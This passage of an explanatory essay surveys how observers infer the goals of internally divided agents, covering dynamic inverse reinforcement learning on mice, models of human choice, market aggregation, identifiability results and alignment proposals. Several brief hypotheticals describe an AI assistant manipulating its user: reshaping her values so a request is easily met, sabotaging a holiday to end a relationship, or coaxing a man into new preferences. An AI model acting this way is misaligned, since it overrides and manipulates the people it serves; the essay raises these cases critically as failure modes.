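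Several groups have since tried to infer these goals from the mouse's behaviour, an approach called reward inference. They look for a reward function, which here assigns a number to each place in the maze, that would give the mouse's path a high total. Most earlier methods assumed that this function never changed.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, allowed it to change gradually. In their model, the reward for being in place *s* at time *t* is

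*r*ₜ(*s*) = Σₖ *α*ₖ,ₜ · *u*ₖ(*s*),

where each *u*ₖ is a fixed map of rewards and the weight *α*ₖ,ₜ shows how much that map matters at the time. They fitted this to 160 short paths taken by thirsty mice and tested it on 40 more. Prediction improved little after two maps, one that rewarded reaching the water and one that rewarded going home. A third map only repeated the water map. The water mattered more at first, and home mattered more after about six seconds. The mice that were not thirsty also needed two maps, for home and for exploring. In both groups, the model predicted new paths far better than two standard methods with a fixed reward function.

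These maps all influence the mouse at once. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead proposes abrupt switches between reward functions, so that only one applies at a time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues developed this idea in a model called SWIRL, which also lets rewards depend on where the mouse has just been. They used much longer records of the thirsty mice, 238 stretches of 500 steps each, and settled on three reward functions, for water, home and exploring.

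*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) fits the same 238 records with a model in which a small neural network uses the mouse's whole path so far to estimate when it is likely to switch. The model also has three reward functions, and it predicted new paths better than SWIRL and two models with a single reward function each.

| Study | Mice | Reward functions | What the functions reward |
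|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Thirsty, in the maze | 2 | Water, home |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Not thirsty, in the maze | 2 | Home, exploring |
| Ke and colleagues | Thirsty, in the maze | 3 | Water, home, exploring |
| Ke and colleagues | In an empty arena | 5 | Various mixtures of pausing, sniffing and other behaviour |
| Sheng and colleagues | Thirsty, in the maze | 3 | Water, home, exploring |

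The table lists two goals for the thirsty mice in one row and three in others. The choice of data probably explains the difference. Ashwood and colleagues selected groups of similar paths, mostly direct trips, so their data contained little exploration.

Three is not clearly the right number for the longer records either. Ke and colleagues found that predictions stopped improving only after four functions, but they reported three for simplicity because the fourth mainly split exploring into two similar maps. Sheng and colleagues also found that predictions levelled off at four, but they chose three, partly because the maze offered two obvious goals and partly to allow comparison with SWIRL.

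That comparison suggests that the rule for switching can matter as much as the number of goals. Both models had three functions, and so the same number of goals, but Sheng and colleagues' model scored −0.65 on new paths, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these scores are natural logarithms averaged over moves, their model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

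All three studies fitted shared reward functions to paths from ten mice, so they do not establish how many goals each mouse had. But differences between mice cannot explain everything, because Ke and colleagues found switches within a single mouse's path.

It is harder to conclude that each of these mice contains several agents. A mouse that drinks, stops being thirsty and goes home could have a single utility function in which the value of water depends on thirst. Even a mouse that still wants water has reason to leave, because of the 90-second limit. None of these models describes one goal working against another, as the woman's evening planner works against the sleeper.

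Sheng and colleagues also tried their method on recordings of people steering a robot arm, and found four phases: approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. They see this as a sign that artificial agents switch goals as animals do. But a person who wants to move a cup has to reach for it before carrying it, so the method may have given separate reward functions to the steps of a single plan.

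A measurement inside the brain would be better evidence. In the arena experiment, researchers had recorded changes in dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, while the mice wandered about. Ke and colleagues compared these changes with their five reward functions. Two correlated moderately with dopamine (0.40 and 0.48), while the correlations for the other three ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The recordings therefore give some support to two of the functions, but little support for the claim that there are five.

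### Predicting people without counting selves

In 2021, Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues ran a larger comparison of models of human choice. They collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment had used, and trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. They constrained some networks more than others.

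Peterson and colleagues found that a network that had to value each gamble separately, as expected utility theory requires, predicted people's choices less accurately than one that could take the other gamble into account. They then found a simpler model that predicted almost as well as the most flexible network. It contains two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and mixes them differently depending on the pair of gambles.

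Because the data are averages over different people, the two functions might belong to two kinds of people, or to no actual person, rather than to two selves within each person. In 2024, Tobias Thomas, Constantin Rothkopf and colleagues found that networks trained on these online choices made systematic errors when predicting choices in a laboratory, apparently because the online participants had chosen more randomly. Some of what a flexible model learns may therefore reflect how an experimenter collected the data.

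Centaur, the most ambitious model of this kind, contains no explicit utility functions. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) built it by training an existing language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a new participant's earlier choices, Centaur predicted that person's next choice better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

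Critics replied that a model can predict people without working as they do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, when most people manage about seven. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let it complete whole experiments by itself, its behaviour drifted away from that of human participants. Predicting only the next choice is easier, because the model can copy patterns from the person's earlier choices.

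Centaur's success shows that an observer can predict much of what people do without first deciding how many agents each person contains. It does not show that people lack goals, since a network might represent goals in a form that nobody has recognised, or that one utility function is a bad model, since a small model can be nearly as accurate as a huge one.

A flexible model is useful here as a benchmark. In 2022, Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed measuring how complete a theory is by

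completeness = (*E*₀ − *E*) / (*E*₀ − *E*\*),

where *E* is the theory's prediction error, *E*₀ is the error of a simple guess, and *E*\* is the lowest error that any model could achieve with the same information. They looked at the cash values that people put on simple lotteries, and found that a version of Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory with three parameters was about 95% complete. Adding more selves to that model could remove at most the last 5% of the avoidable error. On a task where the simple theory was only 40% complete, there would be much more for a second self to explain, although a better account of memory or attention might explain it instead.

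### When one utility function is enough

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of simple models in a 1953 essay. An expert billiard player does not solve equations before each shot, but we can predict his shots very well by assuming that he plays as if he did. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. On this view, an economist could model a person as one utility maximiser even if her brain had several valuation systems.

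This defence works where the predictions have already succeeded, but it gives little reason to trust them under new conditions. If someone tilted the billiard table slightly, a player who really solved equations could include the slope at once, while an expert relying on practice might miss for a while. Similarly, one utility function may fit the man who buys a cheese roll every morning until the roll makes him ill, after which his habits lead to one action and his plans to another.

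Friedman also argued that firms which fail to maximise profits tend to go out of business. This argument does not carry over easily to people, because a woman who ignores her alarm stays in the population, and nobody more consistent replaces her.

One utility function is most likely to be enough when the balance of influence between a person's parts stays the same across the choices we want to predict, just as a couple with a fixed balance behaves like a single consumer. It may also be enough when the balance changes, if the changes don't affect the prediction. For example, we can predict when the woman with the alarm clock will arrive at the office without modelling her as two agents.

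### Markets and people

Much of the success of economic models comes from predicting markets, where individuals' mistakes can cancel out. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that even people who choose at random buy less of something, on average, when its price rises.

Suppose a thousand shoppers each have $10 for apples and pears, and each picks a random point on the budget line. Together they spend close to half their money on apples, an average of about $5 each. They therefore buy about five apples each when apples cost $1, and two and a half when apples cost $2. A single shopper who maximised

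*u* = ln(apples) + ln(pears)

would always spend exactly half on each fruit, so one utility function describes the crowd's average almost perfectly. But it is useless for predicting any one of these shoppers, who might spend nothing on apples or the whole $10.

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) found something similar in auctions. They programmed "zero-intelligence" traders to make random bids and offers, but barred them from trading at a loss. These markets typically achieved at least 97% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders.

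The rules of the auction accounted for most of this result. If a buyer values something at $10 and it costs the seller $4, any deal between them creates a gain of $6, whether the price is $5 or $9. Random prices affect how that gain is divided but not its size. Gains are lost mainly when someone who values the item less buys it first, which is less likely because such a buyer cannot bid as high.

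In 1997, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that when traders make random offers, prices can settle far from the level standard theory predicts if the supply and demand curves have different shapes. So even if a market can divide goods efficiently without rational traders, predicting its prices can still require knowing how the traders think.

In *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), the philosopher Don Ross argues that whole people fit the economic idea of an agent only roughly. An insect fits better because its goals hardly change during its life. People come closest when institutions such as markets keep their goals and options stable. Ross thinks economics works best as a study of the patterns of behaviour that such institutions support, not of what happens inside a head.

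Ross's view explains why someone might look like a consistent maximiser on a trading floor but not at home. But he contrasts people with insects too sharply, since honeybees also seem to change their choices when a decoy option is added. Stable goals do not guarantee coherent choices, even in an animal with few goals to balance.

Success in predicting a market is therefore weak evidence about the people in it. A manufacturer can forecast next year's sales of alarm clocks without knowing why anyone buys them. But the woman's neighbour, whom she pays to knock at six and then pays to go away, cannot use sales figures to decide which instruction to follow.

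## Working out what a divided person wants

Before the neighbour can help the woman, he has to work out what she wants. Doctors, governments and AI assistants can face the same problem. AI researchers have tried to solve it with reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the studies of mice in a maze. A researcher can predict a mouse's path using any goals that fit it, but a helper needs to know the person's actual goals, because two goals that fit the same behaviour can call for opposite kinds of help.

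### From behaviour to goals

To infer a goal, an observer has to assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Suppose a man takes cake instead of fruit. An observer who assumes that he always takes what he likes best will conclude that he prefers cake, while one who assumes that he always takes what he likes least will conclude that he prefers fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such an assumption, a person's behaviour can't rule out any account of what they want. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a complete rule for behaviour, *π*. An observer who knows *π* tries to find *p* and *R* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Every reward function fits, because it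 can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces *π*. Watching the man for longer doesn't help, because an observer who knows *π* already knows what he would do in every situation.

The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the man contains enough information to work out his behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

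- He wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and he follows *π* regardless.
- He never makes a mistake. Whatever he does has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and he takes the highest reward available.
- He makes nothing but mistakes. Whatever he does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and he takes the lowest reward available.

Favouring the simpler explanation also doesn't distinguish someone who maximises *R* from someone who minimises −*R*. If *R* assigns 1 to cake and 0 to fruit, the maximiser takes the cake. −*R* assigns −1 to cake and 0 to fruit, so the minimiser takes the cake too. They make the same choice from every menu, and their descriptions differ by only two minus signs. But a helper who thinks the person's goal is *R* will bring more cake, while one who thinks it is −*R* will take the cake away.

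Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, but they do not prove it. They point out that a sensible account must specify many details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. The problem of the two minus signs remains even if this argument is wrong, because that problem requires only a programming language in which flipping a sign takes little code.

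Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For instance, most of us assume that a woman who is cross with herself for oversleeping did not want to oversleep. If we ask her, her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and we still have to assume that she is trying to tell the truth. That assumption is usually safe, but we could not establish it by observation alone.

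### A dessert he meant to skip

Suppose the man eats at the same restaurant every Friday. He orders dessert by phone in the morning, and the restaurant lets him change his order at the table, though he never expects to. Over ten Fridays, he orders fruit nine times and cake once. In the evening, with the dessert trolley beside him, he takes cake eight times and fruit twice.

Most reward inference assumes one noisy agent who usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, like the people whom Choi and colleagues simulated. AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. If *D* is the utility of cake minus the utility of fruit, then

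*P*(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*)).

The man chose cake in 9 of his 20 choices, so the best estimate of *D* is ln(9/11), or about −0.2. On this account he hardly cares which dessert he gets. If the observer had seen only the evenings, the estimate would have been ln(8/2), or about 1.4, a clear preference for cake.

Now suppose he is one present-biased agent, who multiplies all future utility by *β*. Cake gives him pleasure *c* at once and costs him *h* the next day, and fruit has neither effect. In the morning both effects of the cake lie in the future, so *D* = *β*(*c* − *h*). At the table, *D* = *c* − *βh*. To match his choices, *D* must be about −2.2 in the morning and 1.4 at the table. That gives *c* = 9.0 and *h* = 12.6 if *β* = 0.6, or *c* = 17.9 and *h* = 20.7 if *β* = 0.8. The observer can't tell from his choices how biased he is, but *h* is larger than *c* for every *β* between 0 and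 1, so the observer concludes that he really wants the fruit.

The observer might instead assume two selves, a planner who orders and an eater who sits at the table. The planner then has *D* = −2.2 and the eater has *D* = 1.4.

| Assumed agent | Chance of cake in the morning | Chance of cake in the evening | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy agent | 45% | 45% | He is almost indifferent |
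| One present-biased agent | 10% | 80% | Fruit |
| Two selves | 10% | 80% | The planner wants fruit and the eater wants cake |

The noisy agent is a poor description of him, because his actual choices are about 250 times as probable under either of the last two descriptions. But those two make identical predictions, so his choices can't show which is correct. With two selves, the observer also has to decide how much each self counts. Fruit comes out ahead only if the planner gets more than about 39% of the weight. That figure assumes that both selves are equally noisy. If the eater were less noisy than the planner, the same choices would imply that the eater had a weaker preference for cake.

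Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman automated this inference for present-biased people in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They simulated people walking around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. A naive walker who prefers the café takes the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in, while a sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Their program uses the walker's path to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise.

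In one test, a walker ate donuts on two outings and took a longer route to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues also showed these outings to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this does not show that most people would agree with the program. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's tastes explained a single outing in their own words. They favoured explanations such as the walker not knowing that a nearer shop was open over those involving temptation.

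The bigger limitation is that onlookers can agree about what the walker wants and all be wrong. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these experiments test whether the program's normative assumptions match people's, not whether its answer is right. Evans and colleagues themselves call for another standard for judging such programs.

### Small errors about how people choose

No model of human choice is exactly right, so a helper needs to know how much damage a wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which errors still let an observer infer a goal with the same best course of action as the person's real goal. If the observer assumes that people always choose optimally, the inference tolerates no error. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inference still works as long as, in every situation, the person takes the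 best action more often than any other. The man at the restaurant breaks that condition every evening if fruit is best for him. Under all of the standard models, the inference fails if the observer has the wrong discount rate.

That analysis counted even a tiny difference in the recommended actions as a failure, so it didn't show whether small errors have only small effects. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the same researchers measured how large the effects can be and found that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can lead to inferring a very wrong goal.

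Suppose a woman multiplies next week's utility by 0.90, but the observer thinks she multiplies it by 0.91. At his rate, 91 units of pleasure today followed by 100 units of pain next week are worth 91 − 91 = 0. He could add this package to one of her options in his model of her goals without changing what he predicts she will do, so he can't rule it out from her choices. At her true rate, the package is worth 91 − 90 = 1. A package a thousand times larger is worth 1,000, which could outweigh everything she really cares about. An assistant that pursued these modelled goals at her true rate would steer her towards that option.

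An observer could avoid this problem by assuming that ordinary choices don't carry huge hidden pleasures and pains. Skalse and Abate suggest narrowing the range of possible goals in some such way, but note that the range must still include the person's real goal. Their theorems are about what an observer can guarantee, and the typical error might be much smaller than the worst case.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards may be unable to recover her goal. Its example is a hyperbolic discounter who would like to join a gym and exercise, but would rather go home once she is there. If she is naive, she joins and goes home without exercising. If she is sophisticated, she never joins. If she is "resolute", meaning she keeps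 to the values she had at the start, she joins and exercises.

Someone who wants to help her might ask what she would do if she discounted at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited observation generally can't answer this, because two goals can produce identical behaviour in her but lead a constant discounter to act differently. For example, if the *β* of the man at the restaurant is 0.6, then 60 units of pleasure tonight and 100 units of pain tomorrow cancel out when he chooses at the table, although an unbiased person would count them as a loss of 40. His morning orders would reveal this particular combination. But in nearly every environment some ambiguity of this kind remains, unless the two ways of discounting give the first step into the future the same weight.

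People also make mistakes because they are still learning. A new cook may ruin the dishes she likes best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people whose choices improve with practice. It proves that some methods can reliably infer such a person's preferences, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This may help us infer the cook's preferences, but the man still hasn't learned to refuse the cake after years of eating at his restaurant.

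### Three readings of "what the person wants"

An observer could know everything about a divided person and still not know which of their goals to serve. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that most plans for aligning AI with people ignore this. They model a person as several parts with different goals, a shared view of the world, and a rule for combining those goals. "What the person wants" could then mean the output of that rule, what the individual parts want, or a Pareto-optimal compromise, in which no part could get more without another getting less.

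An AI that acts on the rule's output brings the man fruit when he phones and cake when he is at the table. Kulveit and Hadshar object that aggregation rules are imperfect and can neglect some parts of a person, as votes can neglect a minority. A clever system might also learn how the rule works and change the person so that the rule gives a more convenient output. In their example, someone asks an assistant to make her more productive, and the assistant could do exactly what she asked by making her care less about her friends, family and art.

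An AI that serves the parts would learn what each part wants, then combine those wants by a better procedure than the person's own. Kulveit and Hadshar object that its decisions may conflict with the ones the person makes. They imagine a woman who asks an AI assistant for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue, concludes that she would eventually want to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up.

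They treat Pareto-optimal compromises as another way of serving the parts, so the same objection applies. Pareto optimality also rules out very little. If the planner wants as few Fridays with cake as possible and the eater wants as many as possible, every number of Fridays is Pareto-optimal, because any change would leave one of them worse off.

Parts that disagree about the facts create a further problem. Kulveit and Hadshar cite Andrew Critch's theorem that a Pareto-optimal policy must gradually give more influence to whichever agent predicts events better. Suppose a sociable part of someone gives each party an 80% chance of being fun, a shy part gives it 50%, and they start with equal influence. After five fun parties in a row, the ratio of the sociable part's influence to the shy part's is (0.8/0.5)⁵, or about 10 to 1. The shy part has lost most of its influence over everything, including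 matters unrelated to parties. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel", because a part can predict badly and still want something worth having.

Another approach is to train a large model to imitate the whole person, conflicts included, and then give the imitation more time to think. One objection is that some parts of the person may have values that are easier to represent or compute than others. Those parts could gain influence as the model grows, for reasons unrelated to what the person wanted at the start.

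Asking people how they would like their conflicts settled may only move the disagreement up a level, because people also have conflicting preferences about their preferences. There could again be several stable answers at that level. One commenter on the essay suggested giving up on values and building AI that follows instructions and does no damage. Another replied that people already disagree about what counts as damage, for example over cosmetic surgery.

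### Dividing things fairly between the parts

A more hopeful reply is that a mind made of many utility maximisers would be one of the easier cases. Economists have studied for decades how to divide things fairly between parties with different utility functions. If an AI knew each part's utility function, it could apply one of their solutions.

The best-known solution is John Nash's, from 1950. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, compared with what each would get without an agreement. Let *f* be the share of Fridays on which the man has cake. The eater's utility is *f* and the planner's is 1 − *f*. If they fight over every dessert, suppose the guilt and resentment leave each of them with 0.3. Nash's rule maximises

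(*f* − 0.3)(1 − *f* − 0.3),

which gives *f* = 0.5, or cake every other Friday. Multiplying all the eater's utilities by ten would not change the answer. This is a real advantage, because nobody has to decide whose feelings are stronger, which Schelling found impossible in the case of Captain Ahab.

But the answer depends on what happens without an agreement. If fighting left the planner with 0.5 and the eater with 0.1, the man would have cake on only 30% of Fridays. A part that is good at causing trouble therefore gets a better deal, and many people would not call that fair.

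The answer also depends on how many parts there are. If we describe the eater as two subagents with identical utilities, one that likes sugar and one that likes cream, the eater's gain counts twice in the product and *f* rises to about 0.57. Lee and colleagues proved that, in their model, an observer can split one agent into as many subagents as he wants, and so could change the "fair" answer by redescribing the man. A fair division is manageable once somebody has fixed the parts, their utilities and the starting point. Choosing these is most of the problem when dividing things within one person, whereas they are mostly given when two friends share a pizza.

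### Preferences that no context reverses

Economists used to judge a policy by whether people would choose its results, but that is harder when choices depend on context. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious solution in 2009. They count *x* as better than *y* for a person only if that person never picks *y* when *x* is available, regardless of the other options or how the choice is presented.

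This rule can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because the person could then never pick anything from a menu of all three. It also doesn't require anyone to say which context reveals what the person really wants. For the woman who chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one, the rule ranks the safer bet above the £7 in cash but doesn't rank the riskier bet against either.

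However, the rule often gives no answer. The man takes cake in some contexts and fruit in others, so it ranks neither above the other. It might still rank a £3 slice of cake above the same slice at £5, if he never pays more than he has to. A government could use the rule to justify cheaper desserts, but not to decide whether restaurants should keep the dessert trolley out of sight. Each new context can only remove rankings, so the more we learn about how easily someone's choices shift, the fewer conclusions we can draw from the rule about their welfare.

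Bernheim and Rangel therefore allowed economists to discard choices that people make by mistake, provided there is evidence of the mistake beyond the choices themselves. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step in front of a car. The step is not evidence that they wanted to be run over, because they had not noticed the car. It is much harder to argue that the man has failed to notice something when he takes the cake. To discard his evening choices, an economist would need the kind of normative assumption that the rule was meant to avoid.

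### The inner rational agent

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this way of correcting people's choices. They argued that many behavioural economists picture a human being as an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has coherent preferences, but errors of attention, memory or self-control distort the person's choices. The economist's task is then to "purify" those choices by removing the errors.

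They object that psychologists have found the errors but not the inner agent. Consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when the cake is further back. Even with perfect attention, unlimited information and flawless reasoning, he might still feel more like eating whichever one was at the front. Wanting different desserts in the two cases would not be a logical error, so there may be no pure preference to recover.

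The criticism is weaker when the person says that he made a mistake. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers once they saw the conflict, and an economist who helps them do so doesn't have to assume a hidden agent. But a person's judgment can also depend on when he makes it. The man may say on Saturday morning that eating the cake was a mistake, then decide the following Friday night that he was wrong to be so strict.

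Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunity instead of asking what they would want without their errors. A person has more opportunity if he can choose everything he could before and something else. He doesn't need coherent preferences, or any preferences, for this standard to apply. Sugden argued in 2004 that competitive markets score well on this standard even when people's preferences are unstable, because traders can profit by offering whatever people turn out to be willing to pay for.

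The woman who puts her alarm clock out of reach is a hard case for this view, because she wants fewer options. The bank clients in the Philippines who opened accounts that restricted withdrawals wanted fewer options too. Such an account adds an option on the day the bank offers it and removes options later, so whether it increases opportunity depends on the day we consider. Sugden answers that a responsible person treats all her choices as her own, including unplanned ones, and does not ask others to protect her from them. Some people have this attitude, but the woman who is cross with herself at eight doesn't seem to share it.

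Opportunity also gives little guidance to someone who has to arrange the options. The cafeteria must put something at the front of the display, and the customer has the same opportunities whatever goes there.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self online

Websites and apps arrange options for billions of people, and often judge what users want by what they click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

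In their model, a user sees one item after another, and two selves decide whether to continue. The impulsive self wants the next item with probability *p*, and if it does, the user stays without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gains an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and remains interested after each item with probability *q*. Every item also uses up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the reflective self's expected utility is

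(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the reflective self is interested. The second term covers the time after that, when the reflective self wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps scrolling.

Suppose *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1. The platform can raise *q* by making its content interesting for longer, or raise *p* by making it more "moreish".

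| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Reflective self's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen visits from 10 items to 15, but one raises the user's utility by half and the other reduces it to zero. A platform that measured only the length of visits could not tell them apart, even if it wanted to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a platform can change only *p*, the content that keeps people longest always leaves them with a utility of zero. If the platform changes *p* any further, the reflective self stops visiting and the number of items drops from 15 to zero. This could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

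Moreish content can leave the user better off, up to a point, if what tempts the impulsive self is also more valuable to the reflective self. In this model the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a platform could learn more from whether people come back than from how long they stay.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person like this could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences. They choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, so the utility that the impulsive self gets from each item doesn't count towards the user's welfare. This is a normative assumption, and it comes close to the inner rational agent that Sugden and his co-authors criticise. It seems reasonable for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it, but less so for someone whose reflective self disapproves of all idle pleasure.

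### Targets other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, the paper argues, and a single reward function can't capture values that a person has never learned to trade off against each other. Preferences also change over time and between settings, so it is unclear which ones an assistant should follow when they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward functions suit only narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare all outcomes on a single scale.

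In their view, an AI system should instead follow the standards appropriate to its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A waiter's role is a rough comparison. If the man asks for cake after ordering fruit, a good waiter might mention the earlier order once and then bring the cake. The waiter doesn't need to know which self is the real one, because he can follow the norms of his job on how much to interfere.

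This avoids only some of the hardest questions. The standards still have to specify when an assistant should hold someone to an earlier instruction, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree with themselves. An assistant that manages a person's money, diet and messages has far more influence than a waiter and no long-established norms to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

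In 2025 Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues proposed that AI systems use "thick models of value", which would distinguish a person's lasting values from passing preferences. For the man, such a model might record that he cares about his health and about enjoying dinner with friends, and treat choosing the fruit and choosing the cake as attempts to act on those values. The assistant could then look for something that serves both values, such as a restaurant with better fruit, but if nothing does, it still has to decide between them.

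*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds the difficulty that people form some of their preferences while using the AI. It describes preferences as layered, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and argues that it is unclear which layer an AI should obey. An assistant whose only goal is to satisfy people's expressed preferences can also succeed by changing them. For example, it could coax the man into ordering cake in the mornings too. His choices would then be coherent and he would always get what he asked for, whether or not the change was good for him.
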